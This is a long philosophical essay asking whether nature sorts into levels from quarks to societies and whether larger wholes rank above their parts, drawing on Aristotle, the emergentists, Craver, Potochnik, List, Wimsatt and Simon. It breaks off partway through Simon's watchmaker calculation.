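# Emergent levels from quarks to societies, and whether larger scales stand above smaller ones

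## The series from quarks to societies and the claims made about it

Scientists and philosophers often describe nature as a series in which each kind of thing is made of things of the kind before it. Quarks make up protons, protons join with neutrons and electrons to make atoms, atoms bind into molecules, and the series continues through cells and organisms to societies. Each step in the series is usually called a level, meaning a group of things that share a rank in an ordering of nature, such as all molecules or all cells. Here the ordering is based on composition, the relation between a whole and its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), this picture pervades introductory textbooks and research articles in the life sciences, usually as an unstated assumption, and no general definition of a level is widely accepted.

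Many writers hold that each step in the series brings properties that the step below lacks. For example, a single water molecule is not wet, and a single nerve cell does not remember a face. Some conclude from this that larger wholes stand above smaller ones in a sense that supports talk of higher powers, meaning things larger than a person to which people ascribe authority, agency or sacred worth.

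| Thing | Typical size in metres | Science that studies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarks | No measured size; below about 10⁻¹⁸ | Particle physics |
| Protons | About 10⁻¹⁵ | Nuclear and particle physics |
| Atoms | About 10⁻¹⁰ | Atomic physics, chemistry |
| Molecules | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for most | Chemistry, biochemistry |
| Cells | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for most | Cell biology |
| Organisms | 10⁻⁶ (a bacterium) to 10² (the tallest trees) | Physiology, zoology, botany |
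| Societies | 10⁻² (a small ant colony) to 10⁷ (humanity spread over the Earth) | Sociology, economics, animal behaviour |

10⁻¹⁵ metres is a millionth of a billionth of a metre. The table is simplified, omitting the atomic nucleus and the tissues and organs that most biologists would put between cells and organisms. A bacterium belongs in two rows because it is both a cell and an organism, and a small ant colony takes up far less room than one whale. Size is a matter of scale, meaning a position on a continuous measure, and being larger on that measure does not give something a higher rank.

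### From worth to composition

People ranked natural things long before the table was made. In *The History of Animals*, Aristotle described an "upward scale" from lifeless things through plants to animals. He thought the steps were too gradual for anyone to draw exact boundaries, and he pointed to sea creatures that might count as either plant or animal.

Such a scale ranked things by worth. In *On the Generation of Animals* Aristotle argued that soul is better than body, and so living things are better than lifeless ones. He then graded animals by how finished their young are at birth. Animals that bear live young from the start rank highest. Next are the cartilaginous fishes, which form eggs inside the body and then bear live young, followed by birds and reptiles, which lay complete eggs, and then by scaly fishes, crustaceans and cephalopods, whose eggs keep growing after they are laid.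 Insects, which produce only a grub, come last. Aristotle explained the order by heat and moisture: the more perfect animals are naturally hotter and moister, and a soft lung full of blood is the sign of heat. In the same chapter he also ranked the male principle as "better and more divine" than the female. That judgement has nothing to do with parts and wholes, and it shows how much a ranking of worth can reflect the views of the person who makes it.

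In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle also listed "three degrees of composition": the elements or elementary forces, then uniform materials such as bone and flesh, then complex parts such as the face and the hand. This is recognisably the modern idea. But he added that what comes last in development is first in the order of nature, so even here the finished whole had a kind of priority over its materials.

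Later thinkers built mostly on the ranking of worth. Plotinus, the leading Neoplatonist of the third century, pictured the visible world as flowing down from a perfect One. Medieval writers turned such ideas into the Great Chain of Being, with God at the top and angels, humans, animals and plants on the rungs below. Suber's *The Great Chain of Being* restates the doctrine as an argument that begins from the highest degree of perfection and holds that the chain contains every degree down to the least. The doctrine does not depend on composition, since angels are not made of humans and God is not made of angels.

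Writing between 1830 and 1842, the French philosopher Auguste Comte ranked the sciences themselves. According to *Hierarchy of the Sciences*, an account of his theory, the list runs from astronomy through physics, chemistry and biology to sociology, and a science matures earlier the more general, simple and independent of other sciences its subject is. Comte ordered subjects by generality and dependence rather than size, so astronomy comes first even though astronomers study the largest objects. Modern readers still tend to see the quark-to-society series in his list.

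Composition became central with the emergentists, a loose group of mainly British and American philosophers and scientists who were most active between about 1915 and 1940. They held that evolution had produced new kinds of thing in jumps, each with its own laws. The best known are Samuel Alexander, who expected deity to emerge above mind; C. D. Broad, who argued that some properties of a whole cannot be deduced from its parts; and the animal psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. In Morgan's version, each higher entity is a complex of many lower ones, "within which a new kind of relatedness gives integral unity". The chain now grew upward over time instead of descending from perfection, as it had for Plotinus. The emergentists usually listed only four broad levels: the physical, the chemical, the vital and the mental.

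Even sympathisers thought four levels were too few. As Goldstein recounts in *From Crisp to Confounded*, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler complained that "life" and "mind" were broad labels for the end points of very long series of smaller emergences, and that any particular number of levels was arbitrary. The philosopher George Conger, reviewing the doctrine in 1925, counted 25 levels, including electrons, spiral nebulae and families.

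A group of biologists called organicists did more to shape the present idea of levels. They sought a position between mechanists, who held that living things are nothing more than their chemistry, and neovitalists such as Hans Driesch, who held that life needs some non-physical ingredient. The organicists answered that the missing factor was organisation, which biologists can study without assuming an extra substance. In a 1929 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on levels quotes at length, Joseph Woodger in effect gave a rule for counting levels. If the parts of an organism had no organised parts of their own, there would be one level of organisation. If each part is itself an organised system, there are two, and so on until there are no more organised parts. An animal analysed this way yields organ systems, organs, tissues, cells and parts of cells, each nested in the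 one before. This approach replaced a few levels covering all of nature with many, whose number depended on the thing under study.

The biochemist Joseph Needham named the idea "integrative levels" in 1937. According to *Major integrative levels and the fo‐so series*, Needham recognised eight levels, later authors proposed various and often longer series, and a stricter pair of criteria gives nine. The philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam settled on six in 1958. Careful people have counted the same things and got 4, 6, 8, 9 and 25, so the number probably depends a good deal on who is counting, though that does not show that the nesting itself is unreal.

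The word "higher" stayed in use while its meaning changed from "better", as Aristotle and the medieval writers understood it, to "containing the other things", as Woodger did. The older sense partly survived in the work of Needham, a socialist as well as a biochemist, who read the rise of new levels as progress and expected a more integrated society to come next. Conger had already objected in 1925 that "higher" and "lower" carry misleading suggestions about both space and value. The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge later thought they sounded military, as though higher levels gave orders to lower ones. The word "hierarchy" encourages this reading, since Goldstein traces it to Greek roots meaning "sacred" and "to rule". Herbert Simon and Howard Pattee, who worked on the general theory of hierarchies, distinguished levels of composition from levels of control, where rank depends on who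 or what regulates what, as when a general outranks a platoon that is not a part of him.

### The basic concepts

Arguments about the series rely on a handful of technical terms, most of them from the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science.

Reduction means deriving or fully explaining the facts about a whole from facts about its parts and their relations. A bicycle's pedals, chain and sprockets, and the way they connect, completely explain why pushing down on a pedal turns the back wheel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates three theses called reduction. Ontological reduction is the view that each organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Methodological reduction is the advice to study living things at the lowest possible level. Epistemic reduction is the view that knowledge about one domain can be derived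 from, or explained by, knowledge about another. None straightforwardly implies another. For example, a mechanic can believe that a bicycle is nothing but atoms and still see no point in repairing it atom by atom. Most biologists and philosophers now accept the ontological thesis in some form, and current disputes concern the other two.

Supervenience is a weaker relation. Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts when the higher-level facts cannot differ without some difference in the lower-level ones. For example, if one copy of a newspaper photograph printed in dots shows a smile and another shows a frown, the dots must differ somewhere. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the standard exact definition in 1984. For two families of properties, A (the smiles) and B (the dot patterns), A strongly supervenes on B if, necessarily, whenever a thing has a property F from A, it also has some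 property G from B such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. Under this definition the dots fix the smile, but the definition doesn't explain why they do or imply that anyone could work out the smile from a list of dots.

It also allows many dot patterns to give the same smile. This is called multiple realisation, where many different lower-level arrangements produce one higher-level property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a headache. Two people can have the same kind of headache even though the precise states of their nerve cells differ, and an animal with a different brain might have it too. Multiple realisation is the main reason many philosophers resist saying that a headache simply is a particular pattern of nerve activity.

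Physicalism is the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and completely determine all natural phenomena. If it is true, a copy of a person with toothache that matched every physical fact about them would have the ache too. Philosophers usually take physicalism to entail causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, closure implies that some chain of events in her nerves and muscles was enough to move her arm. Her thirst must then either be part of that physical chain somehow or add nothing that the movement needed. Closure does not entail physicalism, because a non-physical mind that never affected anything physical would make physicalism false but leave closure intact.

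An emergent whole depends on its parts, yet is in some way independent of them. Weak and strong emergence differ in how independent the whole is.

In weak emergence, a whole has new and partly independent properties that the physical facts still fully determine. A tornado, for example, depends at every moment on air, dust and debris, but it persists when any particular speck is replaced, and a meteorologist can understand it well without knowing any particle physics. Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism and closure.

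In strong emergence, a whole has new basic powers or laws that the laws governing its parts do not fix. There is no agreed everyday example. A hypothetical one is a decision to raise a hand that pushes atoms in the arm along paths that the complete laws of physics, applied to those atoms and everything around them, do not account for. Such a decision would break causal closure. The candidates philosophers discuss most are consciousness and free will.

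Another way to state the contrast is by how strong the word "necessarily" is in Kim's definition. On most accounts of weak emergence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the necessity is absolute, so there could not be a world with the same physical facts and no tornado. On accounts of strong emergence, it holds only given the actual laws of nature, and the same arrangement of particles might have had no mind if those laws had been different.

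### Four claims

With these terms in hand, the line of thought that runs from quarks to higher powers comes apart into four claims.

1. Things are ordered in levels.
2. Wholes have irreducible properties, ones that the facts about their parts and relations do not fully explain.
3. Wholes act on their parts. Philosophers call this downward causation: a higher-level thing or property causes changes in lower-level things.
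4. Larger wholes have authority, mind or worth that smaller things lack.

None of the claims in this list implies the next, though writers often treat them as if they did. Levels could exist without irreducible properties, and the mechanists could have accepted every row of the table while expecting chemistry to explain all of biology. Oppenheim and Putnam drew up their six levels to plan a series of reductions.

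A whole could have irreducible properties, ones that cannot be explained in terms of its parts, without those properties affecting the parts or anything else. Most defenders of weak emergence look for some sense in which the whole does make a difference, and they need a further argument to establish it.

Wholes could also act on their parts without deserving any deference. Even if a traffic jam causes individual drivers to brake, in addition to the effect of the car in front, they don't owe it obedience, believe it has a mind, or regret its end.

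The claim about authority, mind and worth combines separate claims, since a court can have authority without having a mind of its own, and a cat has a mind but no authority. It can also hold without the other three claims. Believers in the Great Chain placed God above everything without making God a whole composed of creatures, and a citizen can accept a parliament's authority because people voted for it, whatever the truth about irreducible properties.

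## Do parts and wholes sort into levels?

Most people who speak of levels accept that cells are parts of organisms and that molecules are parts of cells. The claim that nature comes in levels also requires these parts and wholes to fall into shared ranks, with all molecules on one rank and all cells on another. *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (Oppenheim and Putnam, 1958) gives the best-known account of how they might fall into such ranks.

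Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels are, from the bottom, elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the bottom level must divide completely into things from the level just below, so that an animal divides into cells and a cell into molecules. Each level also has its own science, with particle physics at the bottom and economics and the other social sciences at the top. Philosophers call this picture the layer cake. Oppenheim and Putnam planned to unify the sciences by reducing each one to the science of the level just below.

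The rule of one science per level fails quickly. *Levels*, a 2015 paper by the philosopher Carl Craver, points out that neuroscientists study ions, cells, brain regions and the behaviour of whole animals, and that a single theory often covers several of these. The theory of how a rat learns its way around, for example, ranges from memory systems in the brain to the flow of ions through membranes. Several sciences can also study the same kind of thing. Camillo Golgi stained cells with silver nitrate to see their shapes, and Alan Hodgkin measured electrical signals in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Both studied cells, but Golgi would have listed a cell's visible structures as its parts, and Hodgkin its membranes and the paths that carry current through them. These examples don't refute the rule about composition, since the boundaries between sciences could be untidy even if nature had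 neat layers.

Craver's three questions about any use of the word "level" help test that rule: what kinds of item the word ranks, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level.

| Use of "level" | Items ranked | What makes one higher | What puts two on the same level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School years | Pupils | Being further through school | Being in the same year |
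| Size | Things | Being larger | Falling in the same size range |
| Chain of command | People or other agents | Directing the other | Holding the same rank |
| Layer cake | Kinds of thing | Having things of the other kind as parts | Belonging to the same broad kind, such as cells |

The orderings can rank the same things in opposite ways. A sauropod's small brain regulated its enormous body and was also part of that body, so the brain ranked above the body by control and below it by composition. People confuse composition, size and control more easily than they confuse school years with sizes. Most of the difficulty in the layer cake comes from the last column.

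### Parthood as a partial order

A proper part of a thing is any part other than the whole. Proper parthood is a strict partial order. In *The Levels of the Empirical Sciences*, Elgin sets out the three conditions for such an order, using the ranking of sciences as the example. Nothing is higher than itself. If A is higher than B, then B is not higher than A. If A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C.

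The ordinary ordering of numbers also meets these conditions, but it ranks every pair, since one of any two different numbers is larger. Parthood leaves most pairs unranked. For example, neither a kidney nor the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is part of the other.

Two things are not on the same level merely because neither is a part of the other. Blood, for example, consists mainly of plasma, a watery fluid, and of cells, including white cells that contain mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food. The plasma is not a part of any white cell or of any mitochondrion inside one, and they are not parts of the plasma. If that were enough to put things on the same level, the plasma would share a level with both the cell and the mitochondrion. The cell and the mitochondrion would then have to be on the same level as each other, although the mitochondrion is a part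 of the cell. Craver credits this kind of objection to the philosopher Lindley Darden.

Blood also breaks the rule that everything divides into things from the level just below. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blood is nominally a tissue and so should consist of cells, but it also contains water and vitamins that belong to no cell. Suppose rank must rise by exactly one at each step from a part to the next larger thing that contains it. A water molecule in the plasma is two steps below blood, while one in a mitochondrion of a white cell is three steps below, so blood would have to be both two and three ranks above water.

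Someone could avoid this problem by giving the water molecules in plasma a higher rank than the identical ones in a mitochondrion, but then molecules would no longer form a single level, which was the point of the scheme. This solution can also fail, because a single molecule can be part of the same whole by two routes of different lengths. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, consists of the end of one cell, a patch of the next cell and the gap between them. As Craver notes, this makes it neither a cell nor a part of a cell. A receptor molecule on the receiving side is part of the synapse, which is part of a brain region. The same molecule is also part of the cell's outer membrane, which is part of the cell, which is part of the same brain region. The first route takes two steps and the second takes three.

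A looser ranking is always possible for a finite list of things. Each thing's rank is the number of steps in the longest chain of parts leading up to it. Every whole then outranks its parts, because any chain that ends at a part can continue at least one more step to the whole. A whole can rank two or more places above one of its parts, as blood does above plasma. The ranking can also start from the largest thing and subtract one rank for each step in the longest chain down.

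| Thing | Rank, counting up from water | Rank, counting down from blood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 3 | 3 |
| White cell | 2 | 2 |
| Plasma | 1 | 2 |
| Mitochondrion | 1 | 1 |
| Water molecule | 0 | 0 |

Plasma ranks with the mitochondria when we count up and with the cells when we count down. Nothing about blood makes one method correct. The ranks also depend on which parts we list. If a biologist adds the mitochondrion's fluid-filled inner compartment, the route through the mitochondrion gains a step, and the two ranks for plasma differ by two instead of one.

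A complete list of parts might settle the matter, and mereology, the formal theory of parts, supplies a very inclusive one. Its classical version counts any two things, however scattered, as making up a further thing, such as Craver's example of a baseball team's pitchers together with the remains of an old car. If the universe contains a finite number of smallest particles, this version produces ranks that rise by exactly one at every step, because the next-smaller parts of anything are what remains after removing one particle. But a thing's rank then depends only on how many particles it contains, so a boulder ranks above a mouse.

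*Levels* (List 2019) recounts a related objection from Jaegwon Kim. A marble slab consists of smaller pieces of marble, but it is not useful to say that the slab is at a higher level than the pieces. Anyone who wants a ranking that separates mice from boulders has to decide first which wholes matter, and composition does not determine that.

### Exceptions in biology and a reply

Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, argue that cases like blood are normal. Some of their examples come from the biologist Burton Guttman. An ecosystem includes loose molecules of food waste as well as populations of organisms, and a tissue includes the large molecules that hold its cells together. The layer cake requires wholes of one kind always to have parts of the same kinds. Potochnik and McGill deny this, though they don't dispute that every whole may have smaller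 parts.

Organisms are hard to place on a single level because their parts differ so much. Building on an earlier argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia compares a blue whale with a yeast cell. Both are organisms, so they should share a level. But the whale's parts include organs, tissues and cells, while the yeast is a single cell, and its parts are cell components such as a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria. The encyclopedia also counts the whale's gut bacteria among its parts. Since these bacteria are organisms too, the whale would be on the same level as some of its own parts.

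We may also learn little about how two things interact from knowing that they share a level. A squirrel about 0.1 metres high and an oak about 10 metres high are both individual organisms. Some trees produce nearly all their seeds in occasional large bursts, a habit called masting. One squirrel eats too few acorns to drive the evolution of masting, so a biologist studying masting has to relate a whole population of squirrels to an individual tree. Potochnik and McGill report that the time between bursts has come to match the squirrels' generation time of about two years. But the difference in size hardly matters when the question is how fast populations move north as the climate warms, because squirrels carry the acorns and the two species spread over similar distances. Potochnik and McGill propose that ecologists work with scale instead of levels.

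The properties of wholes do not sort neatly into levels either. Potochnik and McGill describe a fish that lies on its side on a stream bed and looks like a fallen leaf. Its camouflage depends on its shape and pigment cells, but also on the leaves around it and on predators that hunt by sight during the day. The camouflage therefore depends partly on things of several sizes that are not parts of the fish.

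Potochnik's *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021) adds a dilemma about what counts as one level down. An elephant's parts include its liver and its sodium ions. If every part is one level below the whole, the liver and the ions share a level. A sodium ion in salt water would then be at a different level from one in the elephant, and the same ion could change level over time. If instead only parts of a certain kind are one level down, someone has to choose the kind. Organs are the usual choice for an elephant, but many multicellular organisms have no organs, so their next level down would be cells. Potochnik concludes that composition nests things inside other things but provides no way to match the layers of one nest with those of another.

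Miller (2024), in *Looking for Levels*, replies that such objections rely on a standard that nobody applies elsewhere. Computer scientists speak of levels of folders, although some files sit in the top folder and others lie many folders down. A file can move between folders or sit at different depths on two computers, but its depth on a given computer at a given time is still an objective fact. Geologists also speak of rock layers, though erosion can bring together layers that do not normally touch, and faults can leave two halves of a layer at different depths. On this view, an ion that changes level is no stranger than a grain of rock that erodes out of one layer and settles in another. On the squirrel and the oak, Miller answers that interaction with oaks was never a good test of level, since solar flares and human environmentalism also affect oaks.

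These comparisons answer part of the objection. The folder example shows that a thing's level can be real even if it changes. But it does not establish levels that hold across nature, because two files that are each three folders deep on different computers may have nothing else in common.

Rock layers are a better model for levels. Geologists can match the halves of a broken layer by its fossils or by the direction of magnetism preserved in the rock. To match levels across living things, biologists would need a similar marker, shared by everything on a level but absent from the parts and surroundings of those things. Miller considers the obvious candidates for life, which are a stable internal state, reproduction and metabolism, and finds that they come in degrees and don't always occur together. Red blood cells keep a fairly stable internal state but carry no genes, while mitochondria have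 their own genetic lineage but lack a similarly robust membrane. Miller grants that the many levels in biology textbooks, such as tissues and organ systems, may be only convenient descriptions, and that science alone probably cannot pick out the right wholes.

Miller therefore turns to a theory based on Aristotle. It starts with wholes, called substances, that do not overlap and together make up the entire universe. Organisms and free molecules are likely examples. The theory has five levels: the smallest particles (if there are any), the larger parts of substances, the substances themselves, groups of substances, and the universe. This gives everything a definite level, but a serious drawback is that an oak shares a level with a free water molecule, while a water molecule inside the oak belongs to a lower one.

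Miller also holds that no atom can pass from being a substance to being a part of one, since a sodium atom could otherwise change level. This seems to mean that the sodium atom in a grain of salt does not survive being eaten, which Miller admits is counterintuitive. Even if we accept this, the resulting series of levels is quite different from the one that runs from quarks to societies.

### Levels inside a mechanism

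Craver keeps the idea of levels by dropping the requirement that they extend across nature. He defines levels within mechanisms, where a mechanism is a set of interacting parts organised so that together they do something none of them does alone. A component's activity is at a lower level than the mechanism's activity if and only if it is part of that activity and contributes to it. A component can itself be a mechanism with its own components, which adds a lower level, and this can be repeated as far as the explanation requires.

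The standard example is a rat learning a maze. The top level is the rat's whole spatial memory system at work. One component is the hippocampus, which can form a kind of map of the maze partly because connections between its cells grow stronger with use, a process called long-term potentiation. One component of that process is the opening of NMDA receptors, protein channels in the cell membrane that respond to a chemical signal.

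Being a component is narrower than ordinary parthood, because a component must contribute to the activity of the whole. Craver imagines Eric, a member of a pool team. His hair is part of him but doesn't contribute to the team's victory, whereas the muscle contraction that drives his cue does. Organisation matters too. If someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama, the mass would stay the same but the ability to process information would be lost. In classical mereology, the hippocampus and the bust would be the same object, since they have the same parts.

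"Higher" then has a clear meaning, but only between a mechanism and its own components. A puffin's heart is at a lower level than the puffin but not at a lower level than an elephant, even though hearts are parts of animals. Similarly, a particular cell can be at a lower level than the hippocampus it is part of, but it does not follow that cells in general are lower than organs. Craver thinks people return to the layer cake view without noticing when they generalize from particular things to kinds.

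"Same level" has almost no meaning on this account. Two components of one mechanism are on the same level only in the weak sense that neither is a component of the other, which is the sense that failed for blood. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of long-term potentiation, receptors and vesicles (small sacs that hold signalling chemicals) are both components of the process. But the binding sites on the receptors and the transport proteins in the vesicles do not belong to the same smaller mechanism, so the account doesn't determine whether they are on the same level. Even identical molecules within one mechanism are sometimes not on the same level.

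Craver accepts these results, but some critics ask what the word "level" adds if it means only that one activity is a component of another. More recently, several philosophers, including Craver and William Bechtel, who helped to develop the account, have defended a flat reading in which a mechanism is a complex network of interacting parts with no separate layers of reality. Even if this criticism is right, mechanisms still have components, but a cell and a society can't be ranked by level unless the cell contributes to something the society does.

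### Map and territory

If parts nest inside wholes but don't sort into layers shared across nature, the layers in textbooks may belong to people's descriptions of nature. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a strong version of this view in the essay *Reductionism* (2008). He calls a person's model of the world the map and the world itself the territory. Engineers who model a Boeing 747 use one description for airflow over its wings and another for the strength of its metal, because nobody could compute its flight quark by quark. Yudkowsky holds that the aircraft itself follows only the basic laws of physics, and that the levels exist only in the map.

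According to Miller, Kim reached a similar conclusion about Oppenheim and Putnam's programme. If physics explains all of chemistry, and chemistry explains all of biology, then physics explains all of biology. The levels in between would be stages of unfinished research. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it "utopian" to skip them, but that may only reflect what scientists can manage.

In *Against Representational Levels*, Jones (2022) argues that the whole hierarchy cannot consist of descriptions. If the sentence "Tibbles is a cat" is true, then Tibbles is a cat. This is not a basic fact of physics, so something more basic must give rise to it. But the fact concerns an animal, not a description, so the relation of giving rise must hold in the world itself. A defender of Yudkowsky's view can answer that the cat simply is a large arrangement of particles, so there is no further fact to explain. Jones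 allows that opponents may reject a premise, and mainly wants to show what they would have to accept if they did. In any case, the argument concerns whether cats depend on other things, which they could do in a world of nests, so it does not restore a level that Tibbles shares with every other organism.

List defines levels by supervenience rather than composition, and his definition applies to both levels of description and levels of reality. He treats a level as a set of possibilities, each of which settles every fact of one sort, such as every chemical fact, and leaves other facts open. One level is higher than another if its facts supervene on the other's facts but not the reverse.

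Two coins can illustrate this. The lowest level records how each coin landed, so it has four possibilities: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. A second level records only the number of heads, so it has three. The full result fixes the number of heads, but one head could be either heads-tails or tails-heads, so the second level is higher and has multiple realisations. A third level records only how the first coin landed. It is also higher than the lowest level, but it is neither higher nor lower than the second, because one head could be on either coin, and if the first coin landed heads, there could be one or two heads in total.

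List's levels therefore form a partial order too. Biological and geological facts may both supervene on physical facts, but neither plausibly supervenes on the other, so the sciences branch like a tree. List adds that there may be no bottom level, only finer and finer ones, and regards this as an open question in science. Yudkowsky's view requires a bottom level, because he holds that it is the only level in the territory.

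List also gives a precise link between descriptions and the world they describe. Any language whose sentences are true or false picks out a set of possibilities, which are all the ways things could be that the language can express. People who take the language at face value accept that one of those possibilities is actual. The facts at such a level are as real as any others, but it takes little to define a level of this kind. A language that can express only whether the number of atoms in the universe is odd or even would have its own level, higher than physics. Since a higher level settles fewer facts than the one below it, "higher" here means less detailed and doesn't imply greater power.

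Some philosophers defend levels more modestly, as a rule of thumb that often helps and sometimes fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Daniel Brooks and Markus Eronen, who argue that levels help scientists choose which details to include and where to look next. Eronen suggests one such rule, that similar things tend to have similar parts. Proteins and genes are both long molecules built from small repeating units, which are amino acids in proteins and nucleotides in genes. The encyclopedia also points out that cells vary so much in size that a size range couldn't easily replace the idea of a cellular level.

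Potochnik doubts that levels are useful even as a rule of thumb. A biologist can take a system apart and study its components without assuming that they form a level, so the success of that method is evidence for the usefulness of parts and wholes, not of levels. The history of the subject also suggests that people soon forget that levels are only a rule of thumb. Herbert Simon, for example, based a theory of levels on the stages by which complex organisms evolved, but then included tissues and organs, which are stages in an organism's development rather than its evolution. Potochnik also worries that looking for levels leads scientists to overlook influences from outside a system, and thinks that networks might be a better starting point.

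Potochnik allows that levels may work in some narrow fields, and the clearest candidate is protein structure. Biochemists distinguish four levels: the sequence of amino acids in a chain, the coils and sheets that stretches of the chain form, the folded shape of the whole chain, and the way several chains fit together. They can use these levels to compare proteins because proteins are built in such similar ways, though many have only one chain and so lack the fourth level.

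## Is larger the same as higher?

Parts nest inside wholes, but nesting leaves most pairs of things unranked. Someone could still call a society higher than a cell because it is larger, usually changes more slowly, has some control over its members, or could not exist without cells. But size, speed, control and dependence are different relations, and they often rank the same two things differently.

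### Size

A whole is at least as large as any of its parts, so ordering things by size and ordering them by composition give the same result along any single chain of parts. A cell is larger than its nucleus, and the nucleus is larger than a molecule inside it. The two orderings can differ when neither thing is part of the other. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, but people don't generally place it above human society in the series that starts with quarks.

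Living things provide closer comparisons. *Thiomargarita magnifica*, a bacterium from Caribbean mangrove swamps, is a single cell about a centimetre long. Males of the wasp *Dicopomorpha echmepterygis*, among the smallest known insects, are about 0.14 millimetres long but have many cells, including nerve and muscle cells. The bacterium is about 70 times as long as the wasp, so anyone who ranks many-celled animals above bacteria must be using a criterion other than size.

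Potochnik and McGill want ecologists to speak of scale instead of levels. They agree that size matters but deny that it comes in ranks. They cite work by the ecologist John Wiens on two species of bird. Over about 10 metres, more birds of one species meant fewer of the other, because they competed for nest sites. Over about 10 kilometres, their numbers rose and fell together, because both species prefer coniferous forest. What determines whether a bird species lives in an area can also vary with scale. It is mostly chance over a few metres, other species over slightly larger distances, habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and climate across a continent.

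An ecologist can therefore mark off a range of sizes in which one process dominates, which Potochnik and McGill call a quasi level. Its boundaries depend on the question, so a range that suits a study of bird habitats may be useless for a study of soil bacteria. Quasi levels give ecologists most of what they wanted from levels without requiring everything in nature to fit into one ranking.

The philosopher Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, thinks that levels are real features of the size scale. He describes a graph that plots how regular and predictable things are against their size, with each step along the size axis ten times larger than the last. He expects peaks around the size of atoms, the size of molecules, and so on, and he identifies levels with these peaks. Things near a peak tend to be stable and to interact mostly with each other, which is why scientists can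 build simple theories about them.

Size matters here because it affects which forces dominate. As an object grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so forces that act on its surface matter less compared with its weight. A speck of dust and a bacterium are both small enough for collisions with water molecules to jiggle them visibly, though they have little else in common. This effect is called Brownian motion.

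Wimsatt also argues that people can't put levels wherever they like. If every doubling made a new level, with two cells at one level, four at the next and eight at the next, the levels would miss nearly every regularity that biologists care about. Embryos do start by doubling, but after a few divisions their cells specialise and divide at different times. The number of cells in an adult animal does not tend to be a power of two.

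Even for Wimsatt, size does not fully determine level. A black hole the size of a bacterium would be far too heavy to jiggle in water as a bacterium does. He therefore adds another test, by which A is at a higher level than B if A responds to B only as part of an average, while B responds to A as an individual. The tiny black hole responds to the total mass of the dust around it, while each speck of dust responds to that particular black hole, so the black hole is higher. But the Sun likewise responds to the Earth's total mass, wherever particular people are standing, while each of us responds to that one star. The test therefore puts the Sun at a higher level than any person, a result that few people who believe in a series from quarks to societies would welcome.

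Nobody has measured Wimsatt's peaks, and it is unclear how anyone would. Something hard for a person to predict may be easy for a computer, so we would need to decide whose predictions count. Many interactions also cross large differences in size. Whale lice a few millimetres long live on whales more than ten metres long, and gravity acts on both. Potochnik and McGill note that organisms tend to compete with others of similar size, eat organisms about ten times smaller, and catch diseases from organisms a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

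Wimsatt anticipates part of this objection. He expects the peaks to become lower and broader among living things, because organisms benefit from using information at any size they can detect. The human eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest unit of light. He uses the term "causal thickets" for cases where interactions are too tangled to describe in levels, and he thinks much of psychology and social science falls into this category. His proposal is therefore most convincing for atoms and molecules and least convincing for societies. It also gives little support to the idea that larger things are higher, since the tallest peaks on his graph belong to very small things.

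### Speed

Larger wholes often change more slowly than their parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explains this using nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls divide the building into rooms, and poorly insulated partitions divide each room into cubicles.

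Suppose the building has two rooms with two cubicles each. The cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in one room, and at 20 and 0 degrees in the other. Heat flowing through the partition between two cubicles changes the temperature of each by 1 degree per hour for each degree of difference. One cubicle in the first room also exchanges heat with one in the second, through the wall between the rooms, but a hundred times more slowly. After three hours, the cubicles within each room differ by at most about a tenth of a degree, while the rooms still differ by about 9.7 degrees. After two weeks, the difference between the rooms has fallen to about a third of a degree.

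Heat therefore spreads quickly within each room and slowly between rooms. In the short run, someone can predict the temperatures in one room while nearly ignoring the other. In the long run, one thermometer per room is enough, because only a room's average temperature affects its neighbour.

Simon finds the same pattern in chemistry and in organisations. A covalent bond, which holds atoms together within a molecule, typically takes eight to ten times as much energy to break as a hydrogen bond, which can hold neighbouring molecules together. A molecule's vibrations are slower than the motions of its electrons, and those are slower than processes within its nuclei. In a company, people usually deal more with colleagues in their own department than with those in others.

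The company example also shows that fast interactions can cover a larger area than slow ones. Simon identifies social groups by who interacts with whom, not by who lives near whom. Two traders who talk by telephone all day may belong to one tightly connected group even if they live on different continents, while two neighbours who never speak belong to different groups.

Bigger things do not always change more slowly either. Potochnik and McGill point out that a population or ecosystem can disappear suddenly, while a new complex of genes can take thousands of generations to evolve. Whether a larger animal is slower than a smaller one also depends on what we measure. Wimsatt notes that an elephant moves its legs less often than a mouse but runs much faster.

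Simon also explains why systems with stable parts are so common. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds 100 stable subassemblies of ten parts each, joins these in tens to make 10 larger subassemblies, and joins the larger ones into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies in all. When the telephone rings, Hora loses only the unfinished assembly.

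Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let E(n) be the average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row without an interruption, counting interrupted steps too. The watchmaker must first reach n − 1 parts, which takes E(n − 1) steps on average, and then take one more step. There is a 1% chance that this step fails and the whole process starts again. So

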